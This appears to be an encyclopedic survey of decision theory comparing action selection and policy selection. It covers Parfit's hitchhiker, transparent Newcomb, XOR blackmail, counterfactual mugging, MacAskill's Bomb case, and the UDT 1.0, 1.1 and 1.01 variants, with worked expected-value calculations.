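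Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is stranded in the desert without money. A driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $10,000 once they arrive, and her predictions are right 99% of the time. She cannot enforce payment, and the two will never meet again. If survival is worth $1,000,000 to him, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × $990,000 = $980,100, compared with 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 for a policy of keeping the money.

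Once the agent is in town, he is certain to survive, so keeping the money leaves him $10,000 better off than paying. Causal and evidential agents therefore keep it, and the driver usually leaves them in the desert. Among agents who reach town, refusers are richer than payers. But being willing to pay makes an agent much more likely to get there, since the driver takes 99 in 100 payers to town and only one in 100 refusers.

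A transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, takes it from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent cannot avoid seeing whether the large one holds $1,000,000. Causal and evidential agents then take both boxes, and a perfect predictor leaves the large one empty for them. The agent has four deterministic policies:

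| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Which forecasts would come true | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Only "one box" | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Only "both boxes" | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Neither | Undefined |

For the last two rows, Meacham assumes that a predictor who can make either forecast come true leaves the large box empty, and he excludes agents for whom no forecast could come true. Stipulations like these are necessary because a policy-dependent environment must specify what happens under every policy. The details can also change which policy is best. Suppose the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if it saw that the large box was full. An agent that takes one box when the large box is full and both when it is empty then gets $1,000,000, as a strict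 one-boxer does, and it does better than the one-boxer whenever the predictor wrongly leaves the large box empty.

In XOR blackmail, the agent's response can bring about an observation that costs it money. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $10,000. An honest and perfect predictor writes to the owner if either the house has termites or the owner would pay $100 on receiving the letter, but not both (a condition called "xor" in logic). The letter explains this and asks for the $100.

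Among 10,000 owners who would pay, the 9,900 without termites get the letter and pay a total of $990,000. The other 100 get no letter but lose a total of $1,000,000 to termites, so the average loss across all 10,000 owners is $199. Among 10,000 owners who would refuse, only the 100 with termites get a letter. They lose a total of $1,000,000 to termites, so the average loss across all 10,000 is $100.

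An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying implies that its house has no termites and it will lose only $100, while refusing implies that the house has termites and it will lose $10,000. Both inferences are correct, but a policy of paying saves no houses, because 100 in 10,000 have termites under either policy. It only causes the owners of the other 9,900 to receive letters. A causal agent refuses, since paying cannot remove termites, and the choice it makes after updating on the letter agrees with the best policy. Barnett also thinks refusing is right.

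Meacham describes another case, which the philosopher Frank Arntzenius published in 2008, in which evidential agents lose money by updating. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. If the agent hears that it will win, it prefers the Red Sox bet because that bet wins more, and if it hears that it will lose, it prefers the same bet because that bet loses less. The evidential agent therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of $7 over the series, while betting on the Yankees every time would earn it an average of $7.

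The bet affects which announcement the agent hears. An agent that bets on the Yankees hears "you will win" nine times in ten, while one that bets on the Red Sox hears it one time in ten. Betting on the Red Sox is a dollar better after either announcement, but it is $1.40 per game worse overall because it makes the agent hear "you will lose" much more often. A causal agent does not treat the announcement as information about which team will win independently of its bet, so it keeps betting on the Yankees. An evidential agent can do as well by choosing its bets before it hears the announcement.

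### The argument from advance commitment

That a policy does best under the prior does not yet show that an agent should follow it after updating. Defenders of policy selection often try to close this gap by considering what the agent would have committed itself to. Applied to counterfactual mugging, the argument goes:

1. Before the toss, paying after tails is part of the policy with the highest expected utility.
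2. An agent that could bind itself before the toss would therefore bind itself to pay.
3. Having or lacking a way to bind itself makes no difference to what it is rational for the agent to do after the toss.
4. So an agent that sees tails should pay, even though nothing binds it.

Given the rules of the mugging, the expected value of paying, judged before the coin toss, is easy to calculate. In less tidy circumstances, it depends on the agent's prior over environments. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to meet this predictor or a second kind, which also asks for $100 after tails but after heads gives $10,000 only to agents who would refuse. If the agent cannot tell the two kinds apart, a policy of paying is worth $2,450 in advance and a policy of refusing is worth $2,500.

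The forecast must also respond to the agent's policy. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor could do better than chance, but an English agent who resolved to take one box would not change the forecast. Followers of FDT would take both boxes here because the predictor does not run anything like their decision procedure. MacAskill thinks this undermines FDT, since the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The example also shows that one cannot tell from a predictor's high accuracy alone what a change of policy would achieve.

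Whether the agent would have bound itself depends on when it had the chance. Meacham treats binding as an extra option that takes the agent straight to the outcome of a chosen plan. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would bind itself to one-boxing only before the forecast, as it did with the contract that fined it for two-boxing. An evidential agent would do so even after the forecast, unless it had known from the beginning what was in the boxes. The argument therefore works only if there was a time when the agent lacked the relevant information, and for a causal agent that time must also come before the forecast.

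Someone who first hears about the mugging after the coin has landed tails never had such a chance. To apply the argument to this person, a defender has to ask what the person would have chosen under earlier, or even hypothetical, beliefs. Meacham considers using the beliefs that an agent ought to have before receiving any evidence.

### Whether a missing binding device excuses a bad result

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from cases in which agents would benefit from binding themselves. In one such case, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the previous one, and offers them to Eve one by one at ever shorter intervals, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces,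 she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of utility.

Taking any single piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. Whatever Eve does about the others, taking that piece gives her a little more apple, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she could take the first hundred pieces and refuse the rest, which would give her almost the whole apple and let her stay in Eden.

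As Meacham quotes them, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that "rational agents who are unable to self-bind" are exploited in some situations. Eve chooses rationally each time, and her misfortune shows only that a binding device would be useful. Meacham generalizes this to the principle that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. This principle would also excuse evidential agents who do badly in transparent Newcomb or the baseball series.

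Meacham rejects this defence by comparing it with a similar one in another dispute. In a case called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in and is waiting for him there. If the man follows causal decision theory, the more confident he becomes that he will go to one city, the better the other looks. Some defenders of the theory point out that this instability disappears if he can toss a coin that Death cannot predict. Meacham replies that a man with such a coin is in a different and much better situation, with an even chance of surviving. The fact that agents would be fine in another situation doesn't explain why a theory should lead them to disaster in this one.

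An excuse would be available if no theory could avoid the bad result without a binding device. Meacham shows that this is not so by constructing one that can. He defines the cohesive expected utility of a strategy as

CoEU(CS) = Σ_i ic(w_i : CS) · iu(w_i).

Here CS is a strategy covering every decision problem, ic(w_i : CS) is the agent's initial credence in the possible world w_i on the supposition that it follows CS, and iu is its initial utility function. The agent finds a strategy that maximises this sum and does what the strategy prescribes for its current problem. This is a form of policy selection in which the agent does what it would have bound itself to do, without needing a device to bind itself. Schwarz places it in the same family as FDT and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, in which agents also choose acts based on which dispositions serve agents well.

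This answers Arntzenius and colleagues, but it does not prove that the agent should pay after tails. Meacham concludes only that the bad results count against standard theories, and he allows that other considerations may outweigh them. Critics of the commitment argument can also use his reasoning, because if adding a binding device creates a different problem, the right choice may differ between the two problems.

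Barnett gives an example of this, developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. The agent could have got a $100 discount by registering in advance, so the best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. The agent cannot remember whether it registered and assigns probability p to having done so. The expected value of joining is $50p − $50(1 − p) = $100p − $50, which is positive only if p is above one half. An agent that had not registered would lose $50 by acting as if it had.

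The gym rewards people for registering, whereas the desert driver gives a lift to any hitchhiker who would pay, with or without a signed contract. The commitment argument can therefore still hold despite the gym example if it is limited to cases in which the benefit comes from what the agent would do later. Barnett argues that a carefully formulated policy-based theory gives the same answer in the gym example as ordinary causal theory.

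### A good plan that is irrational to carry out

Even after this restriction, a critic can accept that the agent should want to be disposed to pay and still deny that it should pay. MacAskill defends such a view, which he calls global causal decision theory. It evaluates acts, dispositions and rules separately, each by its own expected results. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, betrayal can be the right act even though a cooperative character is the right one to have. MacAskill says something similar applies to Parfit's hitchhiker. A disposition to pay saves the hitchhiker's life, but the payment itself only costs him money. On this view, it is not paradoxical for a rational disposition to lead to an irrational act.

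In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute" choice. A resolute agent adopts the best available plan and follows through because it adopted that plan, even if it would otherwise prefer to do something else by then. A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts its later preferences and considers only plans it expects to want to complete. In the desert, a sophisticated agent knows it would keep the money once it reached town, so it can't sincerely offer to pay the driver. A resolute agent can make that offer sincerely and survive. McClennen considered this ability part of rationality rather than a useful departure from it.

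Resolution works best as an answer when the agent actually made a plan. The hitchhiker made one when he accepted the lift, but a person who learns about counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed did not. Meacham points out that his cohesive theory, unlike McClennen's, does not require a plan, foresight or willpower. It therefore covers the person who had no plan, but it cannot use loyalty to an earlier decision as a reason to pay. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to keep that reason by treating the whole dispute as being about something like "cooperating with your past self".

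The cases also differ in what the agent has gained by the time it must act. When the hitchhiker pays, he is alive and $10,000 poorer, which is far better than what would probably have happened if he had not been willing to pay. An agent that one-boxes in front of a full transparent box is also better off than a two-boxer would probably have been. But an agent that pays after tails is $100 worse off than if it had never been the paying type, and the compensation exists only in a branch that did not occur. Someone could consistently endorse keeping to a plan when it has benefited the agent and reject doing so when it has turned out badly, which would support paying the driver but not the mugger. However, this position gives up full policy selection, since only agents who would pay even after losing the toss get the $4,950 expected value that paying has before the toss.

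Barnett rejects the separation between dispositions and acts. He argues that an agent free to choose its action in every problem is in effect free to choose its policy, because a policy is just a collection of such choices. Choosing one box therefore also means choosing to have been the kind of agent that takes one box. He holds that a policy-based theory is still a theory of which act to perform in the problem the agent faces, and differs only in how it calculates the act's expected utility. A causal decision theorist can accept the link between act and policy but reply that nothing the agent does in front of the boxes changes how it was disposed when the predictor examined it.

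### The bomb in the left box

In MacAskill's Bomb case, following the policy has a much worse result. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to forecast its choice. She put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and put nothing there if she forecast Left. Only one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) of her forecasts is wrong. She wrote a note saying that she had forecast Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again, so its choice cannot protect a reputation or influence anyone else.

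Causal and evidential agents pay $100 and live. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left. If its decision procedure had output "Left", the simulation would have too, the box would almost certainly have been empty, and the agent would have saved $100.

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. In advance, a policy of taking Left whatever the agent sees has an expected cost of D/10²⁴ dollars, and the same policy for Right costs $100, so Left is better as long as D is less than 10²⁶. If the agent values its life at $10 billion, the Left policy has an expected cost of a hundred-trillionth of a dollar. After seeing the bomb, the same agent compares losing $10 billion with losing $100.

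MacAskill thinks the second comparison obviously settles the matter. He proposes Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of its situation and of each action's payoff should take the action with the highest payoff. If agents should never be completely certain about the world, he says, a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. He considers this constraint so basic that any theory violating it is unacceptable.

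However, the principle also rules out choices with much smaller losses. The hitchhiker in town is certain of his payoffs, as are the agent looking at a full transparent box and the one that has seen tails. Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs must call paying the driver irrational, and an agent known to live by the principle will usually die in the desert. Bomb follows the same pattern, but it is persuasive because burning to death for the sake of a good policy is much harder to accept than losing $100.

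A reader commenting on MacAskill's post pointed out an ambiguity that affects which policy is best. The boxes are open, so the simulated agent must also see something in Left. If it sees an empty box, it takes Left, as any agent would. The agent can then follow a policy of taking Left if Left is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb. The predictor will forecast Left, and in the one case in 10²⁴ when she is wrong, the agent pays $100 and survives. Judged in advance, this policy is better than always taking Left, so policy selection and updating both recommend Right to an agent that sees a bomb. They disagree only if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

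In that version, an agent looking at a bomb might itself be the simulation. The same commenter considers a selfish person, who cares only about whoever is having this experience now. This person takes Right, because Left will kill them if they are real, and if they are the simulation, they will vanish after choosing and have nothing to lose. Updateless agents usually have utility functions over whole histories of the world, with no marker for which person in the history is "me". A simulated copy with such a utility function would therefore choose Left to save the real agent $100. Another reader replies that before opening their eyes, even the selfish person would have preferred a binding commitment to Left. The first commenter accepts this but sees no reason why someone who never made the commitment should act as if they had.

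### The reply that the branch almost never occurs

Abram Demski, a decision theorist who commented on a draft and then on the published post, defends taking Left in the version where the two methods disagree. He argues that a decision problem should come with a "construction", a definite account of how agents get into it, and that agents should be judged by how they do across everything the construction can produce. The statement of Bomb includes an error rate, so it describes a range of outcomes, not only the explosion. If 10²⁴ agents with the Left policy went through the procedure, about one would burn and the others would each save $100. Nearly all agents with the Right policy would see a bomb and pay. On this view, MacAskill judges an excellent gamble by the one bad outcome he has selected.

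Critics answer that the agent in Bomb can still take Right, whereas someone who has bought a losing lottery ticket cannot get the money back. Because the situation is so rare, the agent has good reason to check whether the note is fake or the error rate exaggerated. If it has checked and is still certain about the bomb, the rarity has no further bearing on which box it should take. A defender of policy selection has to maintain that the agent chose well even though it will burn.

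MacAskill also objects to using the prior as the standard. In his example, he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He claims that an agent maximising expected utility under its prior would have to choose avocado. Demski replies that this confuses an action with a policy. Under the prior, the best policy is to taste both and then eat whichever turns out better, so the agent chooses hummus. This reply is correct, for the same reason that the doctor's best policy used the test result. Meacham likewise notes that his cohesive agents take into account what they have learned, because their strategies assign different acts to different states of belief. The outcome in the sandwich example doesn't depend on what the agent would have eaten if its tastes had been different, so the example doesn't support either side in Bomb.

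### Which agents do better

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection using blackmail. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face a similar threat again. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because agents who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because the victim already faces the threat, so avoiding blackmail is not an option.

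Refusing to pay is not always the best policy to choose in advance. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer threatens a fraction ε of refusers by mistake, refusing costs $1,000,000 × ε on average and paying costs almost $1. Refusing is the better policy only if ε is below about one in a million. If the blackmailer is right 99% of the time, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, so an agent choosing a policy would also pay the dollar.

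Defenders of FDT say its followers end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also includes how often each kind of agent is threatened. He accepts that this wider comparison is sensible for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But even the engineer's choice depends on the environment, since someone might reward agents who follow causal decision theory and punish those who follow FDT.

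One reader of Schwarz's post objected that most of the situations in which FDT does worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and less likely than the favourable ones if it is not. Schwarz answered that he had always meant fallible predictors, so these situations are possible. He agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he preferred to test a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, though he admitted he could not prove that this was the right test. His test counts each situation equally, whether the agent's policy makes it common or rare. Defenders of policy selection instead weight each situation by its prior probability given the policy, and this difference produces most of the disagreement about Bomb.

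Another of his examples targets FDT more specifically. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist at all. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have them and be miserable. This is because FDT agents consider what would happen if the theory had a different output for everyone who uses it, including their ancestors. An agent that varied only its own policy and treated its father's decision as independent would remain childless.

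Schwarz also points out that agents can get many of the benefits of a good policy without a new decision theory. A causal agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse blackmail, and a blackmailer who knows this won't threaten it. A causal agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma with that twin. A hitchhiker who hates breaking promises more than losing $10,000 will pay the driver. These agents would still take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, but Schwarz thinks such cases practically never arise in a world like ours. Motives like these would not lead anyone to pay after tails in counterfactual mugging, where the agent has made no promise and has nobody to protect.

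## Ignoring the observation versus choosing the whole policy

Unlike action selection, policy selection scores options by the prior even after an observation, and it compares whole rules instead of single actions. The literature often treats these two changes as one. Soares and Fallenstein, for instance, call a decision theory updateless if it selects policies, because the agent picks its policy before it updates. But an agent can make either change without the other, and the two changes solve different problems.

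To pay in counterfactual mugging, an agent only needs to use the prior. Suppose an agent that has seen tails compares the policies "pay" and "refuse" by its updated probabilities. It is certain of tails, so paying scores −$100 and it refuses. If it instead considers only the action in front of it, but scores that action by the prior, paying scores $4,950 and it pays. Soares later remarked that not updating explains much of what he had once credited to policy selection, such as FDT agents refusing blackmail.

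### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai published updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009. He later found a fault in it and proposed a corrected version, UDT 1.1, so the original is now called UDT 1.0. McAllister sets out both versions formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent is an algorithm that takes an observation X as input and returns an action Y. The world is a list of programs, some of which may run the agent's algorithm or contain a predictor of it. An execution history records what happens when a program runs. E is a list of these histories, one for each program, and U(E) is the utility of the whole list.

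UDT 1.0 gives each possible output the score

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E)

and returns the output with the highest score. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition".

In counterfactual mugging, one program can represent the world where the coin lands heads and another the world where it lands tails, and U can give each a weight of one half. According to M, returning "pay" on the input "tails" would lose money in the tails program and win the prize in the heads program, where the predictor works out what the same algorithm would do. The algorithm learns from seeing tails which input it is answering, but the heads program keeps its weight in U, so the algorithm pays.

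UDT 1.1 instead scores each input-output map f, which is a deterministic policy:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E).

Here M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The agent finds the best map f* without using its input, then returns f*(X). If it remembers f*, it never has to repeat the calculation.

Neither version specifies how to compute M. As in FDT, computing it requires working out what would follow if the algorithm returned outputs that it does not return. M must also handle *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed. McAllister adds that M does not need complete access to the programs' code.

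Comparing whole policies doesn't remove the need for M. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) consider an agent that asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, then imitates the best one. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's actual function, so to evaluate a replacement, the agent must imagine that the predictor forecasts as if the actual function behaved like the replacement. This is the same kind of impossible supposition that the agent was trying to avoid.

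A poor M can also lead an agent to a poor policy. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The researcher would therefore not release the virus against a system known to refuse. But if M tracks only causal effects, it treats the researcher's forecast as fixed, because the forecast is based on the old code and the system's current choice of policy can't change it. The system therefore sees no benefit in a policy of refusing, and it pays.

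### The two-copies game

Dai found the fault in UDT 1.0 with a simple game. A predictor copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing. There are four maps:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
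| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 has to estimate what copy 2 will do if copy 1 returns A. Suppose M predicts that copy 2 will also return A. Nothing in the game distinguishes A from B, so M should also predict that copy 2 will return B if copy 1 does. Both outputs then score zero. If M instead predicts that copy 2 will do the opposite of copy 1, both outputs score the full prize. Either way the outputs tie, and copy 1 might break the tie alphabetically by choosing A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they win nothing.

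Under UDT 1.1, each copy scores the four maps without using its number. Two maps tie for the highest score, so this version needs a tie-breaking rule too. But both copies do the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same map. If that map is "1 takes A, 2 takes B", each copy looks up the action for its own number and they win. Copies that toss coins would win only half the time.

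Breaking the tie doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the map "1 takes A, 2 takes B" pays $11 and the reverse still pays $10. If M treats the other copy's choice as a fair coin toss, copy 1 values A at $5.50 and B at $5, while copy 2 values A at $5 and B at $5.50, so they win the $11. But if M draws only conclusions that the agent can prove, the extra dollar doesn't help, because no particular payoff obviously follows from copy 1 returning A.

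Dai's correction relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. If one copy has more computing time, or lists the options in a different order, the two may choose different maps.

### Good choices that make a worse policy

In the two-copies game, UDT 1.0 has no basis for choosing between two equally good maps. In other games, it can choose confidently and get a bad result. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses X or Y. A predictor works out what the agent would have chosen after the other result. The agent gets $10 if it would choose X after both results, $6 if it would choose Y after both, and nothing if its choices would differ.

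UDT 1.1 compares the four maps and chooses X in both situations. Under UDT 1.0, the result depends on M. Let q be the probability M gives to the agent choosing X in the other situation, and suppose q does not depend on what the agent does here. Then X scores 10q and Y scores 6(1 − q), so Y is better whenever q is below 3/8. An agent that expects to choose Y after heads will therefore choose Y after tails, and vice versa. It gets $6, and because its expectations about itself are correct, it has no reason to revise them from experience.

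Game theorists call such an arrangement a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only their own. Here the players are the same agent in different situations, and they share one utility function. The best policy is always an equilibrium, but some equilibria are worse, such as the forgetful agent's policy of going left twice.

If M assumed that the agent would make the same choice in both situations, X would score $10 and Y $6 in this game, so UDT 1.0 would get the right answer. But the same assumption would make both outputs worthless in the two-copies game, where winning requires different choices. An agent that compares maps doesn't need a general assumption about whether its choices will match, because each map specifies all of them.

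A similar limit applies to attempts to reach the best policy by changing an agent's beliefs about where it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores this approach for causal decision theory. When several observations are possible, it applies its rule to each one separately and holds the policy at the others fixed. Choosing Y in both situations passes any such test, because switching to X in only one of them loses the $6.

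### Can a better M rescue UDT 1.0?

McAllister argued in a later discussion that UDT 1.0 can win the two-copies game. McAllister's formal definition puts few constraints on M. Suppose M predicts that copy 2 will choose B when copy 1 uses it, and that copy 1 will choose A when copy 2 uses it. Copy 1 then expects to win with A and lose with B, so it chooses A. Copy 2 chooses B for the same kind of reason. They win, as each expected.

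Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had started with the right answer and chosen an M that would produce it. With the same freedom, one could "prove" that an agent makes the best possible choice in any problem, or the worst. Nesov thought M should be a general method for working out what programs will do, and that a designer shouldn't adjust it for each game.

McAllister replied with three conditions on M that don't refer to which choice wins. M must predict with certainty what follows from each output. The agent must get the utility it expects. And if someone interfered with one copy to change its output, the result must be what M predicted for that output. He checked the possible cases for the two-copies game and found that every M that meets these conditions leads to the winning choice.

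This is a better argument, but the conditions don't always lead to the best policy. In the game with prizes of $10 and $6, suppose M assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing Y in the other situation. The agent then chooses Y, expects $6 and gets it, and M correctly predicts that switching to X in only one situation would yield nothing. This M meets all three conditions and still leads to the worse policy. The conditions essentially require the choices to form an equilibrium. They pick out winning policies in the two-copies game only because every equilibrium without randomising wins in that game.

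Nesov also objected to the requirement of certainty. Two different versions of M meet the conditions in the two-copies game, one for each winning map, and nothing in the problem shows which is correct. A general method of inference should therefore leave the other copy's action uncertain. McAllister suggested that a designer could choose between the two versions with an alphabetical rule, but he didn't expect his conditions to be enough for games in general. His example does show that UDT 1.0, as defined, can win. But it wins only if M already predicts a good policy, and UDT 1.0 has no way of finding one.

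### Whether the difference requires several agents

In their main presentation of FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent compare actions. They say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, but that the two versions differ only in certain dilemmas with several agents.

Critics replied that one agent is enough. Suppose you wake up in a red or blue room and must press one of two buttons. In one version, another person is in a room of the other colour, and you both win $100 if you press different buttons. In another, you are alone but wake on two consecutive days in rooms of different colours, with no memory of the first day, and win if you press a different button each day. In a third, you wake only once, and win if a predictor forecasts that you would have pressed the other button in a room of the other colour. The same two policies win in all three versions, namely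 pressing the first button in red rooms and the second in blue rooms, or the reverse.

In another counterexample, an agent will see heads or tails and can then press a button or not. A predictor forecasts the probability p that the agent would press after heads and the probability r that it would press after tails, and pays it p − 100(p − r)². Never pressing pays 0, always pressing pays 1, pressing only after heads pays −99, and pressing only after tails pays −100. An agent that expects never to press, and considers changing only one response at a time from never pressing to certainly pressing, will therefore keep not pressing and receive 0.

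Soares accepted that the restriction to several agents was wrong. He still thought policy selection matters only when winning requires something like several instances of the agent coordinating before any of them observes anything. In his view, transparent Newcomb does not require this, because each instance can wait to see the boxes and then decide.

Whether this is true depends on what the predictor forecasts. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, it forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. In Meacham's version, the agent's response to an empty box matters too. Suppose an agent would take both boxes whatever it saw. If it changes only its response to a full box, Meacham's predictor still leaves the box empty. If it changes only its response to an empty box, its payoff is undefined. It gets the $1,000,000 only if it changes both responses.

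Soares's revised claim therefore nearly restates what policy selection does, but it still helps classify decision problems. In counterfactual mugging, the agent makes only one choice that affects the payoffs, so UDT 1.0 and 1.1 agree. They can disagree when the payoff depends on a combination of responses to different observations.

### How many policies there are

UDT 1.1 has to consider far more options than UDT 1.0. Suppose an agent acts for n steps, choosing among |A| actions each time, and makes one of |O| possible observations after each step. It could have about |O|^n histories. A policy assigns an action to each history, so there are about |A|^(|O|^n) policies. With two actions and two observations, an agent that acts three times has 7 histories at which to act and 2⁷ = 128 policies. With five steps, there are more than two billion policies. With ten steps, there are 1,023 histories,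 and the number of policies has 308 digits.

In an ordinary problem with ten steps, an agent can avoid this search by working backwards through the 1,023 decisions. A predictor can make that impossible by letting the payoff depend on any combination of responses. For every policy, there is an environment that rewards an agent for following it and punishes any deviation. A method that never considers some policies will therefore miss the best one in some environments. Just describing a policy-dependent environment in full can require a separate set of probabilities for every policy.

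Best policies are also hard to find for forgetful agents, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that in some easily described games, every best policy uses irrational probabilities. This is partly why it is unclear whether the problem of reaching a target payoff is in NP.

### When choosing locally is good enough

A later variant, UDT 1.01, goes back to choosing one action at a time, which is safe in some environments. The simplest are those where the prior expected utility is a sum of terms, each depending on the agent's response to a single observation. Maximising each term then maximises the sum, as it did for the doctor. Responses to one observation can still affect payoffs after another, as they do in counterfactual mugging, as long as the effect of each response is the same whatever the rest of the policy is.

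UDT 1.01 starts from a similar condition on observations. In a "locally affine" environment, changing an action in one situation alters the chance of each observation elsewhere by an amount that does not depend on the rest of the policy. Describing such an environment takes about |A| × |O|^(2n+1) numbers, or roughly four million for the agent with ten steps. In a smooth environment, the condition also holds approximately for small changes to any policy, just as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight.

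In these environments, an agent can measure how much its action in one situation influences what it observes in another. For Parfit's hitchhiker, being willing to pay in town raises the chance of a lift from 1% to 99%, so the decision in town has an influence of 0.98 on what happens in the desert. Influence on an unlikely situation matters less, because that situation contributes less to expected utility. As a rough guide, if the probability of the agent's present situation is much larger than its action's influence on earlier events, the ordinary consequences of the action will matter most, and action selection is unlikely to lead to a serious mistake.

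Being able to treat the effects on observations separately doesn't guarantee that an agent can choose its actions separately. In the "surprise game", an agent can take a safe payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the chance that it is prepared equals the probability p that the agent fights. The chance of a fight and the chance of a prepared monster each change in a straight line with p, but expected utility multiplies them:

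0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

This reaches its maximum of 0.5625 at p = 1/4. An agent that treated the monster's preparation as fixed would want to fight more whenever p was below 1/2. It would settle at p = 1/2, where it would get 0.5, no more than if it never fought.

UDT 1.01 handles this by making small adjustments. The agent estimates how likely it is to take each action in each situation, then works out which action would raise its prior expected utility if taken slightly more often, counting the effect on predictors as well as the direct effect. In the surprise game, fighting slightly more often helps when p is below 1/4 and hurts when p is above it. The agent doesn't need to randomise. It can fight whenever its estimate of p is below 1/4 and play safe whenever the estimate is above. If its estimates are accurate, they stay close to 1/4 and it fights about a quarter of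 the time.

How well this works depends on the shape of the payoffs. The game that pays p − 100(p − r)² has only one peak. An agent that starts by never pressing the button can raise p slightly, raise r to match, and repeat until it always presses and gets 1. In the two-copies game, the agent gets stuck if it starts with exactly even chances for both copies, but any difference between the copies' chances leads it to a winning map. In the game with prizes of $10 and $6, an agent that starts with an even chance of X in both situations moves towards X, while one that starts with a 25% chance moves towards Y and gets the smaller prize.

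The hope behind UDT 1.01 is that bad stopping points like this will matter less when there are many situations and therefore many directions in which to improve. Gradient methods often work well for neural networks even though their payoff surfaces aren't simple, but this is only an analogy. An environment that rewards only one exact policy gives an agent no slope to follow until it is already close to that policy.

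## The probability the agent gives to its own policies

UDT 1.01, like many other methods, relies on the agent's estimates of how likely it is to take each action. An agent can score a policy π by E[U | policy = π], the utility it expects given that it has that policy. A conditional expectation normally comes from a joint probability distribution, in this case over policies and environments, so the agent needs a *policy distribution*, the probabilities it gives to the policies it might turn out to have. These probabilities look odd for an agent that is about to choose its policy, and some philosophers deny that it can have them. They can also change which policy scores highest.

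### What a policy is evidence for

Let P(π|s) be the probability that the agent has policy π if the environment is s. The score of a policy is then

E[U | policy = π] = Σ_s P(s|π) E[U | s, π], where P(s|π) = P(s) P(π|s) / P(π).

The division by P(π) means that every policy needs a positive probability. Otherwise the size of P(π) doesn't matter. For any two environments s and s′,

P(s|π) / P(s′|π) = P(s) / P(s′) × P(π|s) / P(π|s′),

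so what a policy is evidence for depends only on how much likelier it is in one environment than in another.

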